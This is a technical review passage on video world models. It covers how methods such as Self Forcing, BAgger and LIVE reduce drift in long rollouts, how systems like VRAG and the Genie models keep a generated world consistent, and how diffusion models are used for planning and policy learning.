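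For longer videos, the model drops the oldest frames from its cache. At first this caused severe flicker, because the model had never worked without Wan's first latent frame, which holds a single image, unlike the later ones. Huang and colleagues fixed this by hiding the first chunk during training when the model generates the last chunk. The model could then make ten-second videos at 16.1 frames a second, compared with 4.6 when it recomputed the cache.

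Quality still falls in videos much longer than the training clips. According to *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, Self Forcing mostly collapses after about a dozen seconds, because its five-second training rollouts don't contain the kinds of error that build up over thirty seconds. Po and colleagues used it to make 50-second videos, which looked good at first but gradually lost movement until the later frames were almost still.

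A model can appear to drift less when its videos barely move, because a nearly still image has few chances to get worse. *Focused Forcing* (2026) reports that Self Forcing scored 41.55 for the amount of motion in long videos. Selecting more carefully which past frames the model uses raised the score to 61.39 and also improved visual quality. The lack of motion may therefore come partly from how the model uses past frames, not only from the training loss.

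### Training beyond the teacher's five seconds

*Self-Forcing++* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on long rollouts, even though the teacher, a larger version of Wan, was built for five-second clips. The student generates a long video, the program picks a five-second segment from anywhere in it, and DMD uses the teacher to correct that segment. If the colours have become garish after 40 seconds, the teacher can still detect the problem because it has learned what five seconds of normal video look like.

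This method kept videos stable for up to 100 seconds, 20 times the length of the teacher model's videos. With more training compute, the model reached 4 minutes and 15 seconds, nearly the longest video that the base model's position labels allow. An optional last stage uses reinforcement learning to improve the qualities the developer chooses to reward.

A teacher that judges five seconds at a time can't detect slow changes. If a red door turns slightly more orange every few seconds, each segment looks fine, but the door may be yellow after three minutes. Cui and colleagues report that objects gradually change like this even while they stay in view. Objects that are hidden for a long time also change, and the model can't yet produce a good video with several distinct events.

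### BAgger: turning a ruined video around

Po and colleagues train the model to recover from its own errors without a teacher. Nobody can supply the corrections that DAgger requires, so they reverse the model's own rollouts. A rollout starts with real frames and gets worse, so the reversed video shows a recovery from bad frames to real ones.

In each round of BAgger, the model extends 27,000 real openings into clips of seven chunks. BAgger reverses each clip and changes the prompt to match, for example from "a person walking" to "a reversed video of a person walking". The four most damaged chunks then serve as history, and the model learns to generate the other three, of which two are its own early output and one is real. The loss ignores the history chunks, so the model doesn't learn to produce the damage. BAgger adds these clips to 55,000 real ones and trains a new model on everything collected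 so far, using the ordinary Diffusion Forcing loss.

Po and colleagues measured drift in 50-second videos as the average quality of the first fifth minus the average over the whole video. They scored quality with two VBench metrics, one for how attractive the frames are and one for technical faults such as blur.

| Model | Drop in attractiveness | Drop in technical quality | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
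| Diffusion Forcing | 5.12 | 7.34 | 81.25 |
| Diffusion Forcing, noise added in use | 7.83 | 12.27 | 75.78 |
| History Guidance | 8.83 | 14.56 | 59.38 |
| BAgger, round 1 | 4.84 | 11.83 | 61.72 |
| BAgger, round 2 | 3.79 | 5.92 | 80.47 |
| BAgger, round 3 | 3.29 | 3.57 | 76.56 |

Three rounds of BAgger cut the drop in attractiveness by 36% and the drop in technical quality by 51%, but slightly reduced motion. History Guidance, which pushes each new frame to be more consistent with past frames, did worst, presumably because it also makes new frames consistent with damaged ones. Plain Diffusion Forcing made colours too strong, and a single round of BAgger overcorrected, leaving them too pale.

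All the models in this table had the same number of training steps, but BAgger took more work overall because its third-round model depends on three earlier training runs and 81,000 generated clips.

BAgger scored much higher than Self Forcing for motion (87.59 to 73.93) but lower for individual frame quality (59.38 to 64.81). Self Forcing had the advantage of a 14-billion-parameter teacher. It also needs only four denoising steps, whereas BAgger uses 20 and doesn't run in real time. Po and colleagues suggest speeding BAgger up with distillation afterwards, though that could bring back the loss of diversity they wanted to avoid.

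### LIVE: finding the way back to the start

LIVE, from February 2026, also reverses rollouts, but the model always has to reconstruct real frames. Huang, Ye and colleagues designed it for models that respond to camera moves or key presses. Training works with windows of 32 frames:

1. The program takes a few real frames from the start of a recording, and the model generates the rest of the window using the recorded actions.
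2. The program reverses the order of the generated frames and of the actions.
3. It adds a random amount of noise to each generated frame.
4. The model tries to reconstruct the real opening frames from this reversed history, and the ordinary diffusion loss measures how well it does.

If the camera pans left from a red door to a window, the model has to pan back from its own generated window and recover the recorded door. The recorded door is the correct answer even if the generated window differs from the recorded one. After the reversal, the frame nearest the door is also the least damaged, so step 3 adds noise to keep the model from relying on that frame and ignoring the others.

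Training starts with recorded frames only, which makes it the same as Diffusion Forcing, and gradually replaces more of them with generated ones. On RealEstate10K, a collection of videos in which a camera moves through houses, the same network scored as follows on PSNR:

| Frames generated | Teacher forcing | Diffusion Forcing | LIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16.87 | 16.59 | 18.11 |
| 128 | 13.59 | 13.82 | 15.91 |
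| 200 | 11.63 | 12.21 | 14.57 |
| 256 or more | 10.58 | 11.51 | 13.89 |

At 200 frames, LIVE's squared error was about 42% lower than Diffusion Forcing's. Its FID stayed near 10 at 32, 64, 128 and 200 frames, while the other methods' FID got much worse after 64. LIVE started from a Diffusion Forcing model trained for 200,000 steps and added 20,000 more. The extra steps don't explain the gain, since training longer with Diffusion Forcing brought no steady improvement.

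The flat FID indicates that LIVE greatly reduces drift, but the falling PSNR indicates that trajectory divergence continues, partly because the camera enters rooms that the model has to generate from scratch.

Without the reversal, the method's PSNR at 200 frames fell to 11.18, below plain teacher forcing, much as SMART got worse when it trained on rollouts that had strayed from the recording. Removing the noise instead lowered PSNR to 13.83, and starting with a single real frame, rather than gradually introducing generated frames, lowered it to 13.58.

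Huang, Ye and colleagues argue informally that LIVE keeps errors within bounds, but they don't prove it. They reason that the model must keep its rollouts good enough to reconstruct the original frames from them. However, training computes no gradients during the forward rollout, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to produce better rollouts. Any improvement has to come from training the same network on reconstruction. The training rollouts also differ slightly from real use because, to save time, the model generates all the missing frames of a window together instead of one by one.

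The LIVE paper doesn't compare LIVE with Self Forcing, because training a one-shot teacher that responds to actions would have taken more compute than the team had. LIVE's advantage over Diffusion Forcing is well supported, but these results don't show whether it beats Self Forcing.

### Can every video run backwards?

Reversing a clip works almost perfectly when a camera moves through an empty house, because the reverse path is just as plausible, but it works less well for events that can't be undone. In DOOM, a reversed clip of a fight shows a dead monster standing up and a bullet returning to the gun while the ammunition counter rises from 49 to 50. A model trained on this clip, labeled with the "fire" key, might learn that shooting adds ammunition.

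BAgger reduces the risk by labelling such clips as reversed in the prompt. Po and colleagues assume that a properly labelled reversed video is still a normal video. This is reasonable for a person walking but doubtful for a glass breaking. A game model could use a similar label for reversed play.

LIVE's formula reverses the order of the actions. This works for a list of camera positions, but key presses would also have to be replaced with their opposites. "Forward" would become "backward", but "fire" has no opposite. Some events also remove information needed to reconstruct earlier frames. Once a player has walked away from a closed door, the latest frames may contain no trace of the monster behind it, so the model cannot reliably reconstruct opening frames that showed the monster.

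In Minecraft, where some actions are irreversible, LIVE improved results at 200 frames from 12.34 to 14.02. The test used randomly generated play and didn't score irreversible events separately. A useful test would count rule violations after events such as a kill or a broken block, as *FANE* did for DOOM.

### How the methods compare

| Method | History in training | Teacher needed | Compute | Longest stable rollout shown | Known cost |
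|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | recorded | no | one parallel pass per clip | worsened soon after 4 seconds in *MIRA* | fast drift |
| Diffusion Forcing | recorded, with noise | no | about the same | 5 minutes measured in *MIRA*, hours observed | drift in broader domains; frames too bright or too dark |
| Self Forcing | its own, 5 seconds | yes | 96 H100-hours after preparation | roughly 12 seconds | frozen motion, lost diversity |
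| Self-Forcing++ | its own, beyond 5 seconds | yes | more, growing with length | 4 minutes 15 seconds | objects slowly change |
| BAgger | its own, reversed | no | four training runs and 81,000 generated clips | 50 seconds, with reduced drift | 20 denoising steps, weaker single frames |
| LIVE | its own, reversed, with noise | no | 20,000 extra steps on 32 H100s | 200 frames with steady FID | relies on reversible actions |

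The rollout lengths depend heavily on the task. Five minutes in three Rocket League arenas is probably easier to generate than one minute of video from an arbitrary prompt, so the table doesn't show that Diffusion Forcing is better than Self-Forcing++.

### What should the teacher know about the past?

Most of the newest methods combine these approaches. *ABot-World-0* (July 2026) starts with teacher forcing because clean history makes the change from a one-shot model more stable. *M4World* (July 2026), a driving model, first trains with DMD on clips of at most 93 frames. It then generates 600-frame rollouts and trains on each new piece with its own earlier frames as history, while the car's movement and the surrounding traffic keep changing.

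Methods that use a teacher differ in how much of the student's history they give it. In *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (September 2026), the teacher evaluates each chunk without any history. Errors in earlier chunks therefore can't distort its evaluation, but it presumably can't detect that a door is red in one chunk and blue in the next. The method also needs a specially adapted teacher, because Wan would treat an isolated chunk as the start of a video.

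*Context-Matched Distillation* (August 2026) does the opposite. Its causal teacher evaluates each chunk in light of the student's earlier output, so it should be able to detect that the door changed colour. The risk is that the teacher, like CausVid's causal teacher, continues a damaged history in the same style. To limit this, the method adds noise to the history, which controls how much the teacher relies on it.

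*LongTake* (September 2026) uses both a one-shot teacher, which evaluates the opening window, and a causal teacher, which evaluates later frames given the earlier ones. The causal teacher is trained on real long videos, so it captures how scenes develop over longer periods than a five-second teacher can. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* similarly argues that the teacher's short context is the main limit on Self Forcing. It cites LingBot-World, whose developers trained a base model on about a minute of context before distilling it.

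A better form of teacher forcing can compete with methods that simulate rollout errors. *MovieRoll* (November 2026) compared teacher forcing by windows with teacher forcing by chunks. The window version scored highest on 10-second videos and led by more on 30-second ones. It also beat a chunk version that trained for twice as long and spent the second half on self-resampling, which simulates rollout errors by regenerating recorded frames. All three models kept their full history, so the result may not apply to a fast interactive model that keeps only a few seconds of history.

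Exposure bias may not be the only cause of drift either. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), also from November, cites reports of colour shifts and blur in models trained on their own output. It adds the intermediate versions of each chunk from denoising to the history, whereas existing methods discard them and pass on only the finished version.

Another way to limit drift is to predict a relatively clean frame further ahead and use it to guide the frames in between, as FramePack does. This works well for a planned camera flight, but in a game the player may turn round before reaching the predicted frame, and the model would then have to discard it and predict a new one.

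## How long can today's interactive models keep a world consistent?

Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model from 2025, can reproduce a place for up to about a minute after it leaves the screen, although its image quality lasts longer. Training against drift trains a model to generate good frames from imperfect ones, but it doesn't give the model a record of anything that has left its context. Developers have tried to supply that record with longer contexts, searches through old frames, stored 3D scenes and ordinary game code.

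### How looking at the sky erased a landscape

Oasis, a Minecraft imitation that the companies Decart and Etched released in late 2024, loses the landscape when the player looks at the sky. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2*, a blog post about a rival model, that looking straight down at the ground in Oasis had the same effect.

Suppose a model's context holds 20 frames, or one second of play, and the player looks up from a village. After a second, the context holds only frames of blue sky, which fit a village, a desert or a forest equally well. When the player looks down, the model has to generate one of these, and the new landscape can be as sharp as the old one.

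Keeping every frame in the context would prevent this, but it would take a lot of computation. A minute of 720p video at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, which Wan's autoencoder compresses to about 360 latent frames, or 1.3 million tokens. Even with a key-value cache, every layer would compare the 3,600 tokens of each new latent frame with all 1.3 million old ones. That is 4.7 billion pairs, nearly as many as Wan needs for a five-second clip, and the model would repeat the comparison at every denoising step for six latent frames a second.

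### Longer and compressed contexts

Chen and colleagues, who built the Minecraft system VRAG, trained several remedies on the same footage and tested memory separately from drift. The memory test uses 60 videos in which the player turns on the spot, reverses direction or walks in a circle, so earlier views return. Each model starts from 100 recorded frames and generates the next 200, about ten seconds of play. They base their claim that compounding error is irreducible on the drift test.

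The memory test is more informative than the drift test because only the memory test allows a fair comparison with the true video. When the player turns back to a house, the earlier frames show what the house should look like.

| Method | Memory test, SSIM | Drift test, SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 frames | 0.455 | 0.297 |
| Last 20 frames | 0.466 | 0.321 |
| Last 40 frames, with stretched position labels | 0.462 | 0.316 |
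| Last 10 frames and 10 sampled older ones | 0.459 | 0.188 |
| Compressed older frames (FramePack) | 0.421 | not reported |
| Fixed-size attention memory | not reported | 0.283 |
| VRAG: last 10 frames and 10 retrieved ones | 0.506 | 0.349 |

The 40-frame version uses YaRN, a technique from language models that rescales the labels marking each frame's position in time so that a network trained on short sequences can accept longer ones. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned this version for 10,000 steps on 80-frame clips, but it did no better than the 20-frame model.

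FramePack keeps the number of tokens fixed by merging frames into coarser blocks as they age. In this version, the finest setting merges 32 positions into one token (2 frames, each 4 by 4) and the coarsest merges 2,048 (8 frames, each 16 by 16). This saves computation but is poorly suited to a memory test, because the frame that shows the house may be one of the oldest, which keep the least detail.

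The fixed-size memory goes further and keeps no old frames at all. It adds information from each stretch of video to a matrix $M$, and a query $q$ retrieves

$$\frac{\sigma(q)\,M}{\sigma(q)\,n},$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function that keeps the values positive and $n$ is a running total that normalizes the result. The matrix stays the same size however long the video gets, so old and new information has to share the space. Training was unstable, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the poor results.

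They conclude that current video models are weak at *in-context learning*, meaning that a model can't make good use of extra frames unless it was trained to. The results support this for models of the size they tested, trained on 17 hours of play. They are weaker evidence about long contexts in general, because going from 20 frames to 40 only extends the context from one second to two, which is too short for most of a circular walk. In the DMLab maze tests by Wang and colleagues, going from 16 frames of memory to 112 did improve recall of older features.

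The sampled history did about as well as the plain models on memory but collapsed in the drift test. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of suitable training. Another possible cause is that older frames in a long rollout already contain errors, so using more of those frames brings in more errors. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models with better memory lost image quality faster.

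### Retrieving the right frames

VRAG has the same total context as the 20-frame model, but it replaces half of the recent frames with frames from places similar to the player's current position. It works as follows:

1. The program stores past frames together with the player's state $s$, which consists of three coordinates and the compass direction the player is facing.
2. It compares each stored state $\hat s$ with the current one by computing $f_{\text{sim}}(\hat s \odot w,\ s \odot w)$. Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is a distance and $w$ sets how much each of the four numbers counts.
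3. It picks the ten closest frames and places them in front of the ten latest ones.
4. The network generates the next frame from all 20, along with the action and the player's state.

Suppose the player stands in front of a red door and turns in a full circle over three seconds. Just before the door comes back into view, the ten most recent frames show only the wall beside it. But the frames from three seconds ago show the view from almost the same position and direction, so the program retrieves them, and the model can draw the door in red.

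The network also has to learn how to use retrieved frames. During training, Chen and colleagues shift the position labels of these frames so that the network can distinguish an old view from a recent one. They add less noise to retrieved frames than to current ones, so that the retrieved frames resemble the slightly imperfect history of a real rollout. They also leave retrieved frames out of the loss and hide the actions attached to them, since a key press from three seconds ago shouldn't move the player now.

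This training matters as much as the retrieval. When the researchers added retrieved frames to a model without this training, the memory score was 0.455, the same as for an ordinary model with ten frames. A version that received the player's position but no retrieved frames scored only 0.436, so the position evidently doesn't help much without images of the place.

The overall gain in Minecraft is modest, with VRAG reaching a PSNR of 17.1 in the memory test, compared with 16.9 for the sampled history. The gain was much larger on RealEstate10K, the collection of videos filmed inside houses, where Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with retrieved frames. SSIM rose from 0.44 to 0.91 and PSNR from 13.0 to 32.2, which means the model reproduced the true frames almost exactly. Houses don't change while the camera moves through them, so a retrieved frame from nearly the same viewpoint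 may contain most of what the model needs to generate.

These tests barely cover some of the method's weaknesses. One is that the four numbers don't record whether the player is looking up or down. In the Oasis case, a frame of the sky and a frame of the village would have the same position and direction, so the program could easily retrieve ten pictures of sky. Chen and colleagues mention that the state could include the full viewing direction, which would fix this.

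Old frames can also be out of date. If the player has broken down the red door since the model last showed it, a search by position will still retrieve frames of the intact door. The search also requires the player's position. Minecraft supplies exact coordinates, but a world that exists only as generated video has none, so a program would have to estimate them from the player's keyboard input and detect when a wall stopped the player. The Wonder model, discussed earlier under distillation, avoids the need for coordinates by matching old chunks to the current one through their stored keys.

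### Storing the place in 3D

A program can build a 3D model of what earlier frames showed instead of keeping the frames themselves. It estimates how far away each visible surface is and stores the surfaces as coloured points in space. When the camera comes back, the program draws the points from the new viewpoint and gives this rough picture to the video model, which fills the gaps and adds detail. The same stored scene can be drawn from any viewpoint, including ones not used in any earlier frame.

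Chen and colleagues chose not to use 3D methods, which they argue often produce lower resolution than direct video generation, allow little interaction and work only within a limited area. They count Genie 2, DeepMind's 2024 model, among these methods. This seems to be a mistake, since DeepMind describes Genie 2 as an ordinary rollout model that predicts latent frames.

In a related argument for Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that worlds generated frame by frame are far more dynamic than those built with techniques such as Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. Those techniques give a consistent place to walk through, but they need an explicit 3D representation. A stored scene works best for things that don't move, such as walls. If a monster walks behind a wall, the stored points record where it was last visible, and the system needs another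 way to work out where it is now.

### Letting a program hold the state

A conventional game has none of these problems, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*. If a player walks away from a locked door, the engine keeps it locked until something unlocks it. Some recent designs combine this kind of stored state with generated video. In systems that Fan and colleagues describe, a game engine or a program written by a coding agent tracks the world's state, and the video model only draws the picture.

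*MultiGen*, *FANE* and *Matrix-Game 4.0* all divide the work this way to some degree. The best evidence that this helps is *FANE*'s much lower rate of rule violations in DOOM, although *FANE*'s state comes from a learned network and can still be wrong.

The program stores only what it has a variable for. It may record that the door is locked and red but not that a sword scratched it, so whether the scratch persists depends on the video model's own memory. Someone also has to write the variables and rules, which is feasible for one game but hard for a model that has to turn any sentence into a world. This is presumably why a coding agent that writes a new program for each world is attractive.

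### From Genie 2 to Genie 3

DeepMind's Genie models follow the other approach, in which the network that generates the world also has to remember it. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) introduced *Genie 2*, which turns a single image into a 3D world that a player can control with a keyboard and mouse. It generates latent frames one at a time by diffusion, using a transformer with a causal mask. They reported that it could remember parts of the world that had left view and render them accurately when they reappeared.

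Genie 2's worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, but most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. That seems close to what the model could do reliably, since the Genie team recalls in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, published by speedrun, that the worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. The published examples came from a slow version of the model, while a distilled version ran in real time with lower quality.

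Genie 3 followed in August 2025, after the team began working with Shlomi Fruchter, one of GameNGen's creators. It runs in real time, and its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. Its visual memory reaches back about one minute. In one example, trees beside a Greek temple look the same each time they come back into view over 40 seconds. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* adds that the model can recall a user's changes for up to a minute.

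Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency "emergent", meaning that it arose from training and doesn't depend on an explicit 3D model of the scene. They also explain that, several times a second, the model has to take account of everything generated so far. This sounds like a long context, a remedy that helped Chen and colleagues very little. If so, Chen and colleagues' result probably reflects their small models and two-second windows more than a basic limit of video models. DeepMind's announcement doesn't explain how the network stores or searches a minute of history fast enough.

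| | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | 360p | 720p | not on its page |
| Frames per second | real time only when distilled | 24 | not on its page |
| Duration, from DeepMind | up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | a few minutes | around a minute |
| Visual memory | some, length not given | about a minute | not on its page |

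The resolution of Genie 2 comes from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, and the other figures come from DeepMind.

### Genie 4 and its planner

Genie 4 works with several of Google's Gemini models. According to Hadsell and colleagues, Gemini Omni, which handles video, anchors the simulation in how real things look and behave, and other Gemini models do the reasoning that helps keep the world coherent. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and changes the steps if the user asks for something unplanned (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

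Suppose the user asks for a knight who opens a door and finds a monster. The planner can have the knight walk to the door, then open it, and then bring in the monster. If the door fails to open, the planner can detect this from the frames and try again. Without a planner, a video model would have to determine the order of events while generating them.

In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. A planner like this could in principle also help with memory, because a sentence like "the door is locked" takes up little space and can stay in the planner's context long after the door has left the video.

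But a caption can't record everything in a picture, and the video model may not follow what it does record. Popular AI collected examples that viewers had found in DeepMind's own footage. A castle tower turned from square to round within about ten seconds, and a second castle appeared as the camera moved. In a motorcycle scene, a rider who started without a helmet reportedly acquired one, even though the prompt states that the driver wears no helmet. If the viewers are right, stating a fact in the prompt didn't guarantee that the video would stay consistent with it. A game engine could keep this detail consistent by storing it as a variable.

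These are viewers' observations of a few clips, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but they match the limitations that Hadsell and colleagues list. Visual details and object permanence (whether things continue to exist when out of sight) can drift over time. The drift becomes more noticeable when a simulation runs longer, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around. All three increase how much the model has to remember, because a longer run has more history, each edit adds something that wasn't in the original prompt, and moving around takes objects out of view.

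Genie 4 also has trouble with text, which is often legible only if it was in the initial description. GameNGen keeps track of ammunition for minutes because the number is always on the screen. Relying on an on-screen number may not work in Genie 4 if the model can't reliably draw a new one after each shot.

DeepMind has published little about how Genie 4 works. Its page for the model doesn't state the network's size, the context length, or whether the model generates single frames or chunks. It also doesn't explain whether the model keeps old frames in the context, compresses them into a memory or retrieves them by search. For Genie 3, the company at least ruled out an explicit 3D representation. Popular AI makes the fair point that a changing tower doesn't prove Genie 4 lacks an internal map of the scene, since it could have one and use it unreliably.

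### One minute or two?

On DeepMind's page, Hadsell and colleagues say Genie 4 supports around a minute of continuous interaction, but two press reports from 28 October gave twice that. Gangwar wrote that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. A Chinese report, 杨 (2026), in *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, also described an increase from about one minute to two.

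The claim of a doubling is confusing, because two minutes is well short of double the few minutes that DeepMind had credited to Genie 3. The comparison is probably with an old cap in Project Genie, the app through which the public uses these models. Genie 3 sessions there were limited to 60 seconds until November 2026, when Google raised the limit to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

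This doesn't explain why DeepMind gives one minute for Genie 4 on its own page. Two minutes may be the model's maximum, and one minute the length users can count on. The lower figure is safer to use, partly because it is more recent. According to the page, subscribers can now use the model, and Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced this access in *Genie 4 is now available* on 18 November, three weeks after the press reports.

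Session length, picture quality and memory are separate limits. Under the old cap, a Genie 3 session ended at about the time the model's visual memory ran out, so users had little chance to notice any forgetting. In a three-minute session, a player can walk away from a red door, explore for two minutes and come back. Unless Google has also extended the memory, the model may no longer have any record of the door's colour.

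### How published models compare

Other developers have published the designs of models that match Genie 3 on speed and resolution. *Matrix-Game 3.0* is faster than Genie 3 at the same resolution, and its reported memory is about as long. Wonder is slower, but its developers published measurements of camera control, which DeepMind hasn't done on its Genie pages.

The evidence behind the durations varies a great deal:

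| Model | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | a few minutes, with a minute of memory | DeepMind's figures and example videos |
| Genie 4 | around a minute | DeepMind's figure and example videos |
| *Matrix-Game 3.0* | about a minute of memory | its developers' figure |
| *MIRA* (Rocket League) | five minutes | measured image quality |
| *MultiGen* (DOOM) | 256 frames | measured similarity to the real game |
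| VRAG (Minecraft) | 200 frames, about ten seconds | measured similarity when earlier views return |

*MIRA* reports the longest measurement, but its score compares sets of images and would stay the same if a car changed colour whenever it left the screen. VRAG's test is the only one in the table designed to measure memory, and it covers ten seconds. The evidence that larger models have minute-long memories comes mostly from examples their developers selected. Popular AI notes that DeepMind also shortened its demo sequences for Genie 4, so a smooth clip is weak evidence about a full session.

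Popular AI proposes a test that would work for any of these models. The user puts an object behind a wall, walks away, comes back, and checks whether the same object is still in the same place. Repeating this many times with delays of 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds, and counting every failure, would show how each model's failure rate changes with time, instead of giving a single figure. The test would also separate memory from picture quality, because a different object in the same place would count as a failure however good it looked.

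## Which kind serves an agent better for planning and learning?

The better kind depends on when the agent chooses its actions. An agent can use a one-shot model to compare complete plans, because it writes out each plan before the model generates anything. Training or testing a policy (the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes) normally requires step-by-step rollout, because the policy can't choose action 11 until it has frame 10.

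| Use | What the agent supplies | Does the model need a fresh action at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among plans | several complete lists of actions | no |
| Training a policy inside the model | a policy that changes as it learns | normally yes |
| Testing a policy before deployment | a finished policy | yes, or once per group of actions |

The last row has two answers because some robot policies commit to a second of movement at a time. A model can then generate that second of video in one shot before it receives the next group of actions.

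### Planning by generating the whole future

A conventional planner searches for the list of actions with the highest predicted reward, using a learned model in place of the real environment. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, argue that this rarely works as described, because a powerful search finds plans that score well only through the model's errors. Their system, Diffuser, merges the search with the generation. It treats a plan as an array of states $s$ and actions $a$, with one column per moment:

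$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_T \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_T \end{bmatrix}.$$

To control a robot, the program works as follows:

1. It observes the robot's current state and fills the array with noise.
2. The diffusion network removes a little noise from the whole array. Each entry draws only on nearby moments, but repeated passes make distant parts of the plan fit together.
3. A second network, trained to predict total reward, gives the direction in which a small change to the plan would raise the reward. The program moves the plan slightly that way.
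4. The program sets the first state back to the robot's true state and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and the program starts again from the new state.

In effect, Diffuser samples plans from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)},$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of recorded behaviour and $R(\tau)$ the plan's total reward. For a maze, the program can instead fix both the start and the goal and let the network fill in the path between them. The first move then depends on the destination, which is why Janner and colleagues generate all the moments together.

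In three mazes, Diffuser averaged 119.5 on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert. The best method that learned without a model averaged 47.0. A conventional planner that had the true rules of the maze scored 16.2, so prediction errors can't explain its low score. The only reward was at the goal, which could be hundreds of steps away, and the search seldom found it.

Diffuser had no such lead on nine sets of recordings of simulated robots that run and hop. It averaged 77.5, compared with 78.9 for Trajectory Transformer, which models the same kind of data autoregressively. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary prediction model inside a conventional planner, it did no better than random. They conclude that its strength comes from combining planning with generation rather than from more accurate predictions.

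### Learning from jointly predicted futures

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion World Model*, use joint prediction to train a policy from recordings. Their model receives the current state, one action and a target for the total reward to come, and it generates the next several states and rewards together. The training program uses them to estimate the value of the action:

$$\hat Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, \hat r_{t+h} + \gamma^H Q\big(\hat s_{t+H}, \pi(\hat s_{t+H})\big)\right].$$

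The sum contains $H$ predicted rewards $\hat r$, with a factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The last term is the current estimate of all rewards after those, if the policy $\pi$ acts from the predicted state $\hat s_{t+H}$. A one-step model must run $H$ times to produce these predictions, using its previous output as input on every run after the first, while Diffusion World Model runs once.

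Ding and colleagues compared the two on the same running and hopping tasks, with three learning algorithms. A score of 1 matches an expert.

| Learning algorithm | With a one-step model | With Diffusion World Model |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 0.368 | 0.679 |
| IQL | 0.432 | 0.641 |
| PQL | 0.537 | 0.610 |
| Average | 0.446 | 0.643 |

The average gain is 44%, ranging from 14% for PQL to 85% for TD3+BC. With one-step models, performance usually peaked at a horizon $H$ of one or two steps and then fell, while Diffusion World Model maintained its performance even at 31 steps. However, a model that predicted 32 steps at a time performed little better than one that predicted eight.

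The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compounding error, because the one-step model also has to predict the results of the learning policy's own actions, which may be unlike anything in the recordings. Diffusion World Model generates futures that resemble the recordings regardless of what the policy would do, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this restrains the policy's value estimates. In a closer test, they replaced the diffusion model with a Transformer that predicts step by step. With TD3+BC and IQL, the Transformer averaged 0.48 and the diffusion model averaged 0.66, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

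The same two algorithms scored 0.693 and 0.601 without a world model. Joint prediction therefore mostly removed the harm caused by a one-step model.

### Plans that depend on luck

Both systems generate futures to match a requested good outcome, which can make a risky action look better than it is. Suppose a corridor always leads to 5 points, while a door leads to 10 points one time in ten and otherwise to nothing, for an average of 1. If a program requests a future from Diffusion World Model in which opening the door earns 10 points, even a perfectly trained model will always show the points behind the door, because only recordings with that outcome match the request.

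Diffuser's formula has a similar bias. If the recordings contain both choices equally often, the corridor gets a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$ and the door gets $0.1 \times e^{10} + 0.9 \times e^0 \approx 2{,}204$. Diffuser would therefore choose the door about 15 times as often as the corridor. Averaging many samples from a model that only predicts the result of each action would give the door its true average of 1.

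A good outcome can also depend on later actions that the agent won't take. Diffusion World Model predicts futures from only the first action, so those futures reflect what the recorded players did next. If the players always shut a door before a monster got through, opening the door looks safe, even for a policy that never shuts doors.

The usual remedy for a wrong prediction is to replan. Diffuser carries out one action, observes the result and generates a new plan. If a player opens a door expecting treasure and finds an empty room, the next plan starts from there. But the player has already opened the door, and the new plan may count on treasure behind the next one. Replanning therefore helps most when the agent can easily undo a bad move. In their maze experiments with Diffuser, Janner and colleagues didn't need to replan and carried out the whole plan without feedback.

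Janner and colleagues sped up replanning by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising the result, much as SceneDiffuser does. In one walking task, using a tenth of the usual denoising steps reduced performance only slightly.

### Choosing among plans with a video model

The luck problem is smaller if the agent proposes the actions and the model only predicts their results. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video models in this role. The agent, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, proposes a few plans, and a video model generates the result of each. The agent picks the best plan and carries out all or part of it in a conventional simulator. It then observes the actual outcome and proposes new plans.

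In the main task, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. It can make up to ten decisions to get a better view, and at each one it compares two four-move plans. The generated views also serve as extra evidence about the object. Without a video model, the agent was right in 50.3% of 551 trials.

The *World-in-World* leaderboard lists success on this task next to a visual quality score, the average of two automatic ratings of how good the images look. "Tuned" models had extra training on video with matching actions.

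| Video model | Success, untuned | Success, tuned | Quality, untuned | Quality, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 58.3% | 62.6% | 0.478 | 0.380 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4% | 60.3% | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| SVD | 57.7% | 61.0% | 0.371 | 0.363 |

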